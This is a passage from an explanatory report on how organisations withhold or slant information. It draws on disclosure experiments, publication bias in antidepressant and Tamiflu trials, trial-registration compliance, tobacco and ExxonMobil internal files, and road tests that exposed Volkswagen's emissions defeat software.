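| Senders who showed a 2 | 25% | 41% |
| Senders who showed a 3 | 71% | 85% |
| Senders who showed a 4 | 91% | 98% |
| Senders who showed a 5 | 97% | 98% |
| Average hidden number | 1.85 | 1.62 |
| Average guess after a blank | 2.29 | 2.23 |

With one sender, receivers overestimated hidden numbers by 0.44 on average. This small error was enough to stop the unraveling. A sender with a 2 earned about 17 points by showing it and could expect more by hiding it, because the average guess for a hidden number was above 2. Senders with a 3 did better by showing it, but more than a quarter hid it.

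Sheth also paid receivers to predict how often senders would show each number. With one sender, these predictions implied an average hidden number of 1.99, which was slightly above the true average but well below the receivers' guesses. Receivers therefore guessed higher than their own beliefs justified. Their predictions were about right for low numbers, and their main mistake was to underestimate how often senders show middling ones.

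Receivers' guesses after a blank improved somewhat with practice, falling by about half a point over the 30 rounds, although nobody told them what the hidden numbers had been. Sheth also cites an auction experiment by Robert Forsythe and colleagues (1989), in which buyers gradually learned to assume the worst. Readers of real disclosures get less practice of this kind, since they never see the results a company successfully hides and so can't use them to correct their guesses.

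### Adding a rival

In the version of the game with two rival senders, each sender had a separate number. The receiver saw both messages, guessed both numbers and picked a preferred sender, who then had a 75% chance of being the one paid. When one sender showed a number and the other sent a blank, receivers nearly always picked the one who had shown the number.

That gave senders a reason to disclose middling numbers, and they did so more often. The numbers that stayed hidden were now lower, but receivers' guesses hardly changed, so the average overestimate grew from 0.44 to 0.62. Sheth had expected receivers to be more suspicious of a blank when they saw it next to a number, but found no sign of this.

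Receivers still earned more than they did with a single sender. They saw fewer blanks, and they could avoid senders who hid things. Receivers earned more even when Sheth excluded the benefit of choosing between senders, though that result was only marginally significant (p = 0.054).

Sheth's senders competed like two helmet makers who could not reveal anything about each other's products. In *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, Wu and Ye (2021) ran a test with 197 University of Arizona students in which opponents disputed the same fact.

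A computer drew a ball from a box of three red and seven blue ones. Neither the sender nor the receiver could see it. The sender chose one of three detectors. The first was always right, and the second reported nothing. The third always reported a red ball as red, but also reported a blue ball as red one time in five. The receiver saw the sender's choice and the detector's report, then guessed the colour. Receivers earned money for being right, and senders earned money whenever the receiver guessed red. The third detector works like the lenient helmet test in Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory, because a report of "red" is right 68% of the time and so is still worth following.

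Senders chose the lenient detector 66% of the time, and receivers followed its red reports 86% of the time. Wu and Ye then added a second sender, who earned money when the receiver guessed blue. This sender saw the first result and could run another detector. With the second sender, receivers guessed correctly 93% of the time, up from 86%.

First senders chose the lenient detector 18 percentage points less often when a second sender could contradict them, but it was still their most common choice. In theory, this threat should have pushed them to use the perfect one. Wu and Ye attribute about a quarter of the extra information to the change in first senders' behaviour and the rest to second senders' own tests. Second senders and receivers made enough mistakes that first senders earned as much with the lenient detector as with the perfect one.

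So an opponent helped mainly by bringing new evidence, and much less by pressuring the other side to be candid. As in the most favourable theories, though, the second sender could run a perfect test for free. Wu and Ye also cite an experiment by Marco Battaglini and colleagues (2019) in which several committees with different preferences advised a legislature. The extra committees did not produce significantly more information, apparently because the extra advice confused the people receiving it.

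### Telling readers about the interest

Another common safeguard is to require interested parties to disclose their interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that this can leave readers worse off. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full results.

The 147 participants, students at Carnegie Mellon University, acted as advisers or estimators. Advisers examined a jar of coins closely and wrote down a suggested value. The six jars used held $18.16 on average. Estimators read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and made an estimate. Estimators earned more the closer they got to the true value. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. Some estimators received a note in large bold type about the incentive for high estimates, and others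 were told nothing about it.

| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy (disclosed) | Adviser gains from high estimates (not disclosed) | Adviser gains from high estimates (disclosed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
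| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

When the note revealed the conflict of interest, advisers raised their suggestions by another $4. Estimators moved only about $2.50 further away from the advice, and that change was not statistically significant. The estimators' errors grew and their earnings fell, though the drop in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052).

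Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect readers to discount what they say. Advisers may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further experiments on both mechanisms.

One flaw in the coin-jar experiment is that nearly everyone undervalued the coins, so inflated advice was often closer to the truth than honest advice. When the conflict was disclosed, the average estimate was $18.14, almost exactly right. Estimators still lost money because individual estimates were far too high or far too low.

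Cain's second study used the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which people could judge better than the coins. The 261 participants kept the same partners for all four rounds, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $204,000. Those who gained from high estimates suggested about $236,000 when the estimator didn't know this and about $255,000 when the estimator did. This time disclosure made estimators discount the advice significantly, which tended to improve their estimates. According to Cain, disclosure still affected earnings much as it had with the coins.

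People find it hard to disregard a number once they have seen it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure 50% too high or 50% too low. Some read a warning that whoever supplied the figure wanted them to answer too high or too low. The suggested figures pulled answers strongly towards them, and the warnings made no significant difference. Cain also cites a mock-jury study by Reid Hastie and colleagues (1999). The median award was $15 million when the plaintiff's lawyer proposed damages of $15 million to $50 million, and $50 million when the lawyer proposed $50 million to $150 million. The jurors knew whose side the lawyer was on, and the judge had told them that the recommendation was not evidence.

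Not every experiment finds that disclosure backfires. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, note that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm in some studies. They argue that the favourable experiments tend to make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor with a conflict of interest may believe the biased advice, so the patient has less to detect. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used the coin-jar task again with advisers who had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make things worse and may be unnecessary when advisers have to compete for clients.

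### Doctors reading about drug trials

In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012), physicians reacted more strongly to a declared interest than the students had. The researchers sent 269 physicians summaries of trials of three invented drugs. They varied the quality of the methods across three levels, changing features such as randomisation, blinding and sample size. They also varied the funding statement, which named a drug company, named the US National Institutes of Health or was missing.

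The physicians could tell strong methods from weak ones, but at every level of quality they were less willing to believe and act on a trial if a drug company had paid for it. *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?* (Darrow, 2012) reports that this worried the researchers, who thought a trial's methods should matter more than its sponsor.

The physicians may have discounted company trials too much, but the experiment can't establish that, because the drugs did not exist and there was no true answer to compare with their judgments. In *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (NEJM, 2012), a physician replied that they were right to be wary. Readers can't tell from one trial's good methods what the sponsor withheld from others, so the right discount depends on how sponsors actually behave. Dismissing every company trial would go too far, since some of the best evidence about a drug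 may come from its maker.

In the coin-jar experiment, the true value of the coins was known, so the estimates can be checked against it. Estimators whose advisers gained from accuracy knew that the advisers' interests were aligned with their own. Their estimates still averaged more than $2 below the advice, which was already too low. They gave good advice too little weight, whether because they distrusted the advisers or because they relied too much on their own brief look at the jar.

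Later trials did not find the same reaction among doctors. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014) randomly assigned 354 general practitioners to read summaries of real industry-funded trials. The summaries disclosed only the funding, both the funding and the researchers' conflicts of interest, or neither. The trial found no evidence of a large effect on the doctors' confidence in the conclusions. It was designed to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (2019) gave Dutch psychiatrists a summary of a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic. Disclosing industry funding had no measurable effect on how reliable or relevant they thought the results were, although they were more critical when the trial reported a positive outcome.

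The Dutch psychiatrists with more research experience found the trial less credible, and those who met drug company representatives or received company money found it more credible. These correlations don't show that the meetings or money changed anybody's mind, but they suggest that readers may differ in how much they discount a trial after seeing the same funding statement.

### From small games to governments and firms

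Sheth's players earned about £12 for a session of about 70 minutes. A company hiding a dangerous fault may have billions at stake, which gives it stronger reasons both to hide the fault and to worry about getting caught. The experiments cannot show which effect would be larger, so their percentages are poor estimates of how often a real company or government would withhold something. The experiments are better evidence of how readers reason and what changes when the experimenter alters one feature of the game.

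Regulators and financial analysts should be more careful than a student who sees a jar for ten seconds, because they have more at stake, more time and more knowledge. But experts can still be swayed. Cain cites a study by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) in which changing a property's listing price shifted professional estate agents' valuations of it.

Withholding is easier to notice and interpret in the games than in real life. Sheth's receivers saw a blank where the number should have been, and knew that the number was between 1 and 5. A reader of a company report may not know that a test took place, or what results were possible. If people are too trusting when they can see the gap, they will probably do worse when nothing draws attention to it. Sheth also cites several studies of voluntary disclosure outside the laboratory that found incomplete unraveling, so the pattern is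 not just a product of the game.

Sheth matched receivers with new senders every round to keep reputations from forming, whereas governments and firms face many of the same readers for years. A party that expects to need those readers' trust later may be more candid than a student who will never meet the receiver again. But concealment damages a reputation only if somebody eventually discovers it, and discovery is less certain outside the laboratory, where there is no experimenter who always knows the true numbers.

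The psychology of individuals may not apply to organisations. Moral licensing depends on an adviser feeling less guilty, and a report that passes through lawyers, managers and press officers has no single author whose guilt matters. Exaggerating to offset the discount readers are expected to apply does not depend on guilt, so it is more likely than moral licensing to appear in official statements.

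## Drug trials compared with regulators' files

In a laboratory game, the experimenter knows what the sender withheld. Outside the laboratory, drug regulation comes closest to this. A company seeking to sell a new drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage (Phase II and III) trials. The FDA also receives the plan for each trial before it starts, so the company can't hide a failed trial from the agency or change its measure of success afterwards. When the FDA approves a drug, it releases its own reviews of the evidence, which researchers can compare with the medical journals to count what is missing. Readers of most other disclosures, such as the test scores that AI developers publish, have no complete file to compare them with.

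For this reason, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) treat the FDA's reviews as a gold standard in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. But the files leave out trials that a company runs after approval, and the FDA does not always release everything it holds. For *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, researchers requested the FDA's data on six antidepressants. The documents they received lacked the average improvement in nine well-controlled trials, none of which had shown a significant benefit. The researchers found data for four of the nine on a company website.

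### Twelve antidepressants

In 2008, Turner and an earlier group of colleagues compared journal articles with FDA files for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. The FDA counts a trial as positive if the drug clearly beat placebo on the *primary outcome*, the measure of success that the company named in advance. It counted 38 of the 74 trials as positive. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of this and similar studies, reports that journals published 37 of those 38. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published, 11 were published with a positive message, and 3 were published as negative or questionable. In all, 31% of the trials went unpublished.

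A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently successful. The real success rate was 51%, and nearly a quarter of the apparent successes were trials the FDA had not judged positive.

Because a trial measures many outcomes, its sponsor has several ways to present a failure as a success. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* follows the same 74 trials and 31 newer ones. The FDA considered 52 of the 105 negative or questionable, and 25 of these were published in journals. Ten of the 25 were reported as positive because the article left out unfavourable outcomes or presented a secondary outcome as the primary one. In five more, the abstract concluded that the treatment worked although the trial had not shown it. Only ten of the 52 were published without either distortion. A careful reader might catch a misleading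 abstract by reading the rest of the article, but nobody could have spotted the switched outcomes without the FDA's reviews.

To combine trials that use different depression scales, researchers convert each result to an *effect size*. This is the difference in average improvement between patients on the drug and patients on placebo, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely patients' scores vary. The overall effect size for the 12 drugs was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, or 32% higher. On a depression scale with a standard deviation of 8 points, the drugs' advantage over placebo would be about 2.5 points according to the files and about 3.3 according to the journals. If scores follow a bell curve, a random patient on the drug improves more than a random patient on placebo about 59% of the time according to the files, and 61% according to the journals.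 The drugs beat placebo in the complete record, so the published results overstated a real benefit.

The exaggeration varied from drug to drug. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, the effect of fluoxetine (Prozac) was 10% smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals, and the effect of nefazodone was 41% smaller. Every fluoxetine trial had appeared in a journal, so missing trials can't explain the 10% difference for that drug.

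The published articles gave little sign that anything was missing. Analysts often look for withheld trials by plotting each trial's effect against its size. Results from small trials vary widely, so if the unfavourable ones are withheld, the remaining small trials show larger effects on average than the large trials do. No such pattern was visible in the plots for these drugs, even though nearly a third of the trials were missing.

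The comparison can't show who was responsible for each missing trial. The company may never have written the trial up, or editors may have rejected the article because they preferred positive results. Editors are less likely to be responsible for switched outcomes, since whoever writes an article decides which result to put first.

### Four newer drugs

In a 2022 paper, Turner and colleagues repeated the exercise for the four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. They called a trial transparently published if the journal article agreed with the FDA about whether it had succeeded. All 15 positive trials met this standard, but only 7 of the 15 negative ones did.

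| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Patients | 12,564 | 13,747 |
| Negative trials published transparently | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Effect size in FDA files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Inflation | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The figure of 4 in 37 for the older drugs differs by one trial from the 2008 counts, which doesn't affect the comparison. Inflation halved in absolute terms but fell less as a share of the effect in the files, from about a third to about a fifth.

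The remaining inflation came entirely from two drugs, one of which was vilazodone. Five of its seven trials were negative, and none of those five appeared in a journal. Its effect size was 0.16 in the regulators' files and 0.28 in the journals. Companies had transparently published every trial of the two newest drugs, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, and their effect sizes were virtually the same in both sources.

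The other drug, desvenlafaxine, had one unpublished negative trial and two that appeared only in a joint article with a positive conclusion. The article pooled their results and used a different method for patients who had dropped out, and the combined benefit became statistically significant. When Turner and colleagues pooled the primary results the FDA had reported, the effect size was 0.10 and not significant. The joint article did give the two trials' separate, non-significant results, but only from the fifth page of its results section.

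When Turner and colleagues counted only the doses the FDA had unambiguously approved, the inflation for the newer drugs disappeared, with an effect size of 0.33 in both sources. But the FDA approves the doses that did well in trials, so this analysis leaves out many of the results a company would have had reason to withhold. The sample is also small, with only four drugs. The 15 negative trials are not 15 independent decisions, because a company that withholds one negative trial may well withhold others.

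### Registration as a disclosure rule

Trial registration became normal, and then compulsory, in the time between the two groups of drugs. A registry is a public database in which researchers describe a trial before they have its results. The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. In 2004 a committee of leading medical editors announced that their journals would publish only trials registered in advance, and in 2005 registrations rose by 73% in five months. A 2007 law then required registration for many trials. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, researchers covered by the law must register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results within 12 months of the trial's primary completion date. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* lists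 observational studies, behavioural studies and first-phase drug trials among those exempt from the law.

Registration limits omission in two ways. Readers can see that a trial exists, so they can notice a missing result, like the blanks in the laboratory games. Researchers must also name their primary outcome beforehand, just as the helmet maker fixed its three tests in advance. Suppose a useless treatment is measured on 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck. Researchers who can pick the outcome afterwards have about a 40% chance of finding at least one false success to report, compared with 2.5% if they name one outcome beforehand.

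*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government body. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered in advance, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 onwards were registered before publication, and only 2 (8%) found such a benefit. Twelve of these 25 found a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. If their investigators had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, the success rate might have been similar to the rate before 2000.

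This suggests, but doesn't prove, that registration caused the fall. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some explanations, because researchers compared treatments with placebo about as often in both periods and nearly all trials of this size get published. They could not rule out better ordinary care for heart patients, which would leave less room for a new treatment to help. The institute had also become much more involved in running the trials.

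Their list of trials shows that what was measured also changed. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which are easier to improve than survival. Later trials mostly counted deaths, heart attacks and strokes. This can't account for the whole decline, because on a rough count the success rate among trials that measured such events still fell from 7 in 14 to 1 in 21.

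Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the registry opened, so many were probably under way before anybody could register them. Registering late could still have stopped investigators from changing their chosen outcome at the end, but the rule now requires registration before the first patient enrolls.

Very large trials in general also have a low success rate. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that only 33 of 120 such trials showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome.

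Registration may also have helped negative antidepressant trials get published. Turner and colleagues give registry numbers for 8 of the 15 negative trials of newer drugs, and all 8 reached a journal in some form. Of the 7 without a number, 6 never did. Five of those six were vilazodone trials, so the difference may reflect how that drug's developers behaved more than any effect of registration. Registration did not prevent the misleading joint article about desvenlafaxine, whose two trials both had registry numbers. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major role in the improvement since 2008, but add that lawsuits and publicity about hidden antidepressant trials might have produced much of it anyway.

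### How well sponsors obey

Many sponsors break the law that requires them to post trial results. According to the FDA (2026), 29.6% of the trials that are past their deadline and very likely covered by the law have no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. In March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials.

Compliance with Europe's newer rule has been worse. Since 2022, sponsors of drug trials there have had to publish results on the CTIS registry, normally within a year of the trial's end. Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* describes an audit of the first 234 trials whose results fell due. Sponsors had reported 116 on time and 20 late. TranspariMED, the campaign group that Bruckner founded, describes the other 98 as not fully reported. The auditors also found 47 documents submitted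 as results that omitted the number of participants, some of the primary outcomes, or both. A regulator that checked only whether a file existed would have counted these as compliant.

Fines deter sponsors only if sponsors expect to pay them. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* puts the American fine at $14,724 per study per day, or more than $5 million for a trial that is a year late. But in 2022 Turner and colleagues cited a tracker showing over $5 billion in uncollected fines. The FDA's March reminders asked for voluntary compliance. In October the agency sent formal letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, according to Russo (2026) in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

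Universities and governments, which don't sell drugs, have often been worse than companies at reporting trial results. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, a 2018 study of an older European registry, found that half of all trials had missed the reporting deadline. Drug companies had reported results for 68% of their trials, and universities, hospitals and other academic institutions for 11%, according to The Scientist's *About Half of Clinical Trials Go Unreported in EU*. A 2020 study of the American rule found that results were reported on time for 41% of trials and not at all for 36%. Sponsors outside industry were more likely to break the rule, and results of trials sponsored by the US government were the least likely to be reported on time, according to Clinical Trials Arena.

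Trial results can go unreported for reasons other than being unfavourable. In its announcement, the FDA accuses companies of suppressing bad news, but its figure of 29.6% counts missing results without separating favourable from unfavourable ones. A professor who has moved on to the next grant may neglect the paperwork whatever the trial found. Some companies probably hold back results deliberately. A working paper on trials from 2007 to 2019, described in UCLA Anderson Review, suggests that commercial sponsors often withhold results for strategic reasons when they face competition for a drug in development.

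Some sponsors never get round to reporting their results, so readers can't treat every overdue result as a failed trial. This makes it safer for a sponsor with bad news to stay silent deliberately because, as in Dye's model, readers can't tell it apart from those that are silent for other reasons.

Compliance is better when the FDA has asked for a particular study. In July 2026, RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* reported on drugs that the FDA had approved on condition of further research. Sponsors had completed this research for nearly nine in ten of the drugs and published the vast majority of the results.

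### Sponsored trials and independent ones

Even if every sponsor published everything, a company's trials might still favour its products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, pools research from 75 papers that compare company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of sponsored ones did. Cochrane rated the evidence for the first finding as moderate quality and for the second as low. The data on harms were too sparse to show whether sponsored studies differed from others.

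The usual quality checks did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies were as good as others at assigning patients to treatments fairly and keeping track of them. They were better at blinding (keeping patients or staff from knowing who receives which treatment), but their conclusions matched their own results less often. So in the experiment with invented drugs, the physicians who discounted company trials at every level of quality had some justification.

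The reviewers attribute the difference to an industry bias that standard checks miss. Choosing what to measure, or what to compare the product with, could produce such a bias even in a flawlessly conducted trial. A more innocent explanation is that companies and public funders study different things. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that industry may design trials to show that a drug works, while their government institute funds trials of questions whose answers are unknown. Both explanations probably contribute to the ratio of 1.27.

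### The Tamiflu reports

Oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu, shows how much a journal article can leave out. Before the 2009 influenza pandemic, the United States alone had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of the drug. Health agencies in several countries expected it to prevent complications such as pneumonia, and American officials said it would also cut hospital admissions. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traces most of these claims to a single 2003 article that pooled ten of Roche's own trials.

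The FDA knew about the same ten trials and had already concluded from the fuller record that Tamiflu had not been shown to reduce complications. It required Roche to say so on the label and cited the company for claiming otherwise. Other American agencies relied on the published article, and the FDA never publicly challenged them.

Doshi and his co-authors were updating a Cochrane review of the drug and wanted Roche's *clinical study reports*, the documents that companies write for regulators. These often run to thousands of pages and include the trial's plan, methods and detailed results. They contain far more than the published versions. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* summarises an analysis by a German assessment institute, in which study reports gave complete information on 90% of 12 required items, compared with 46% for journal articles and 51% for reports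 in trial registries.

In December 2009 Roche promised to release full study reports for the ten trials within days. It then supplied about 3,200 pages, which contained only parts of the reports. Its reasons for withholding data kept changing. Two months before the promise, it had said other researchers were already working on a similar analysis. On the day of the promise, it said the reviewers had refused to sign a confidentiality agreement, which would have required them to keep both the data and the agreement's existence secret. In 2010 it questioned the reviewers' independence, and in 2011 it said they had all the detail they needed. Doshi and colleagues tell this from their own side of the dispute, but they quote Roche's replies with dates.

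The European Medicines Agency gave the reviewers tens of thousands more pages after a freedom of information request. It could not supply the full reports of at least 15 trials because it had never asked Roche for them. Cohen (2012) added in *Roche responds* that the largest treatment trial was unpublished.

The reviewers learned from these documents how many trials existed and what the placebos contained. They found serious adverse events in trials whose published articles had reported none. They also saw that investigators might classify a case of pneumonia as either a complication of influenza or a side effect, which changes how well the drug appears to work.

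By 2014 the team had obtained 107 study reports on Tamiflu and a similar drug, zanamivir, including reports from both manufacturers. In *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014) analysed 20 Tamiflu trials with 9,623 participants. Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, and had no significant effect on hospital admissions. It caused nausea in about one extra adult in 28 and vomiting in one in 22. When taken as a preventive, it reduced the share of people who developed symptomatic influenza by about three percentage points.

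The results for pneumonia were less clear. Patients on Tamiflu reported it less often, but the difference was not significant in the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form. No trial had defined pneumonia or any other complication, so Jefferson and colleagues concluded that the trials could not show whether the drug prevents complications. Full study reports can reveal what a company left out of its articles, but they can't make up for poor measurement in the trials themselves.

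Roche rejected the review. Its American subsidiary, Genentech, objected in *Response to Cochrane's Review of Tamiflu Clinical Data* that the reviewers had used only 20 of 77 available trials, left out observational studies and ignored data on individual patients. Genentech also pointed out that regulators in about 100 countries had approved the drug. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Tamiflu spat* (2014), a Roche spokesman alleged significant errors before the company had received the full report, and the reviewers called one of Roche's claims disingenuous.

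The complaint about 77 trials is weak. The review covered only placebo-controlled trials in people exposed to naturally occurring influenza, and Roche itself had told the reviewers in 2011 that many of its other studies, done in healthy volunteers, were unlikely to be useful in such an analysis. The point about individual patients is stronger, because such data let analysts separate people who had influenza from people with similar symptoms. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* describes a later analysis, with Roche funding, that did this and found that Tamiflu shortened symptoms by about a day in patients with confirmed influenza and did nothing for the rest. The two sides therefore roughly agree on how much the drug shortens the illness.

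They disagreed more about serious illness. *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* later combined the study reports with newer trials, some independent of industry, and found no significant reduction in hospital admissions. The patients were in their mid-forties on average and few were hospitalized, so the analysis could have missed a small benefit.

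The reviewers put all 107 study reports online in April 2014, according to CEBM, Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine. Regulators have since opened more of their own files. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of its letters explaining why it had turned a drug down. Before that, companies could give investors their own version of the reasons. BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* reports analysts' impression that companies have since become more forthcoming about these decisions, because the letter would now contradict a misleading account.

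## Company and hospital reports checked against internal files and outside measurement

Drug companies have to give regulators a nearly complete file on each new drug. Companies in most other industries don't, so outsiders can check their claims only if a lawsuit or leak reveals internal documents, or if someone measures the product independently.

### Internal files

Internal papers are useful because their authors were writing for colleagues and usually didn't expect the public to read them. They can still be slanted, for instance to protect a research budget. They also show only what somebody in the company knew, and the people making its public statements may have believed something else.

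The largest collection of internal files concerns tobacco. In January 1954, weeks after agreeing on a joint campaign, the tobacco companies told newspaper readers across the United States that there was no proof that smoking causes lung cancer. The year before, Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, one of those companies, had reviewed the research for his employer and concluded that it tended to confirm the link. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote in a memo that nicotine is addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In 1994 the company's chief executive told Congress under oath that he believed nicotine was not addictive.

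Outsiders first saw many of the Brown & Williamson papers that year, after a paralegal who had worked on them for a law firm leaked copies. American states then sued the industry, and settlements in 1998 required the companies to make millions of pages public. One memo can't establish what a whole company believed, especially thirty years later, but the files as a whole helped persuade a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, to rule in 2006 that the companies had conspired to deceive the public. The collection still has gaps because the companies withheld papers they considered legally privileged.

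The oil company ExxonMobil's records are easier to check because its scientists made numerical forecasts. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared these forecasts with what happened. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists, and found 16 projections of global temperature made between 1977 and 2003. Twelve came from models the scientists had built or run, mostly with academic partners. The other four were outside forecasts that the scientists had passed on. The internal documents came from the archives of a news site and a research group, and from ExxonMobil's own website.

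Supran and his co-authors counted a projection as accurate if it matched the later temperature record within the margin of error. On warming per decade, 10 of the 16 projections passed, or 63%. When they adjusted for how much carbon dioxide and other influences on the climate had actually changed, 12 of the 16 passed. Some projections were high and low versions of the same forecast, and if each graph or table counts only once, 10 of 12 passed the first test, or 83%. The published range of 63% to 83% reflects these different ways of scoring the same forecasts. The company's scientists projected an average of 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for 18 academic and government models from the same era.

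Nobody in 1982 could know that these forecasts would come true, so their accuracy doesn't prove that the company was dishonest. Its scientists' confidence at the time is better evidence. The uncertainty in their projections was about 21%, compared with 16% for independent scientists, and the company's scientists never suggested that there might be no human-caused warming. In reports written between 1979 and 1985, they predicted that the human effect would become detectable around 2000. In 1995, the UN's climate panel announced that scientists had detected it.

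The company's public statements were very different. Its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said in 1999 that climate projections rested on unproven models or "sheer speculation". In 2004 the company said that scientific uncertainty still limited its ability to determine the human role in recent climate change. Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that the models weren't good enough to tell what would happen at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide rather than 450, although an Exxon projection from 1982 implies a difference of 1.3°C between those levels.

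ExxonMobil replied that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong, and pointed to a 2019 ruling in which a New York judge cleared it of misleading investors. But that case was about how the company had accounted for the future cost of climate regulation, so the ruling doesn't show whether its statements about climate science matched its research.

A better objection is that five of the 12 documents containing projections were published papers, so the company hardly kept its forecasts secret, although it told scientists and its own managers something different from what it told everyone else. Another is that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999, so Exxon's files can't show that Mobil's earlier advertisements contradicted what Mobil knew. Neither objection applies to the statements the merged company made after 1999.

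The researchers have interests too. Supran and colleagues disclose that two of them gave expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to divest from fossil fuels. The study's catalogue entry lists the Rockefeller Family Fund among its funders. These interests matter little for the accuracy figures, which anybody can recalculate from the public documents, but they matter more for the public statements, because the researchers chose which ones to quote. An earlier study by Supran and Oreskes partly reduces this concern, because it classified a whole set of Mobil and ExxonMobil communications and found that most of them promoted doubt. There may also be more sceptical internal reports that never came out. But ExxonMobil holds the company's internal files and has already published some of them in its defence, so it could release any that would help and has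 a motive to do so.

### Volkswagen on the road

The second record in the Volkswagen case was a set of measurements by engineers at West Virginia University. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, hired them to find out how much pollution diesel cars emit in ordinary driving. The engineers fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on five routes in California, on highways, in cities and up and down hills (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). All three models were certified as meeting the American limit on nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs.

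On the road, the first car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the second emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third stayed at or below the limit except on the hilly route, where it emitted about ten times the limit. The university's WVU Today later identified the first two cars as Volkswagens in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

California's regulator also tested those two cars in its own laboratory, on the rollers used for official tests. Both passed, one emitting about half the limit and the other a little over a third. The engineers began the road tests with warm engines, which should, if anything, have lowered the readings, because a cold start normally produces more nitrogen oxides.

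Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anybody of cheating, and warned that their conclusions applied only to these three cars. In September 2015, after regulators had demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted that its cars contained software to defeat the test, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during official tests and cut them back at other times. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the violation notice from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which lists inputs to the software that closely matched the official test procedure, including the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure.

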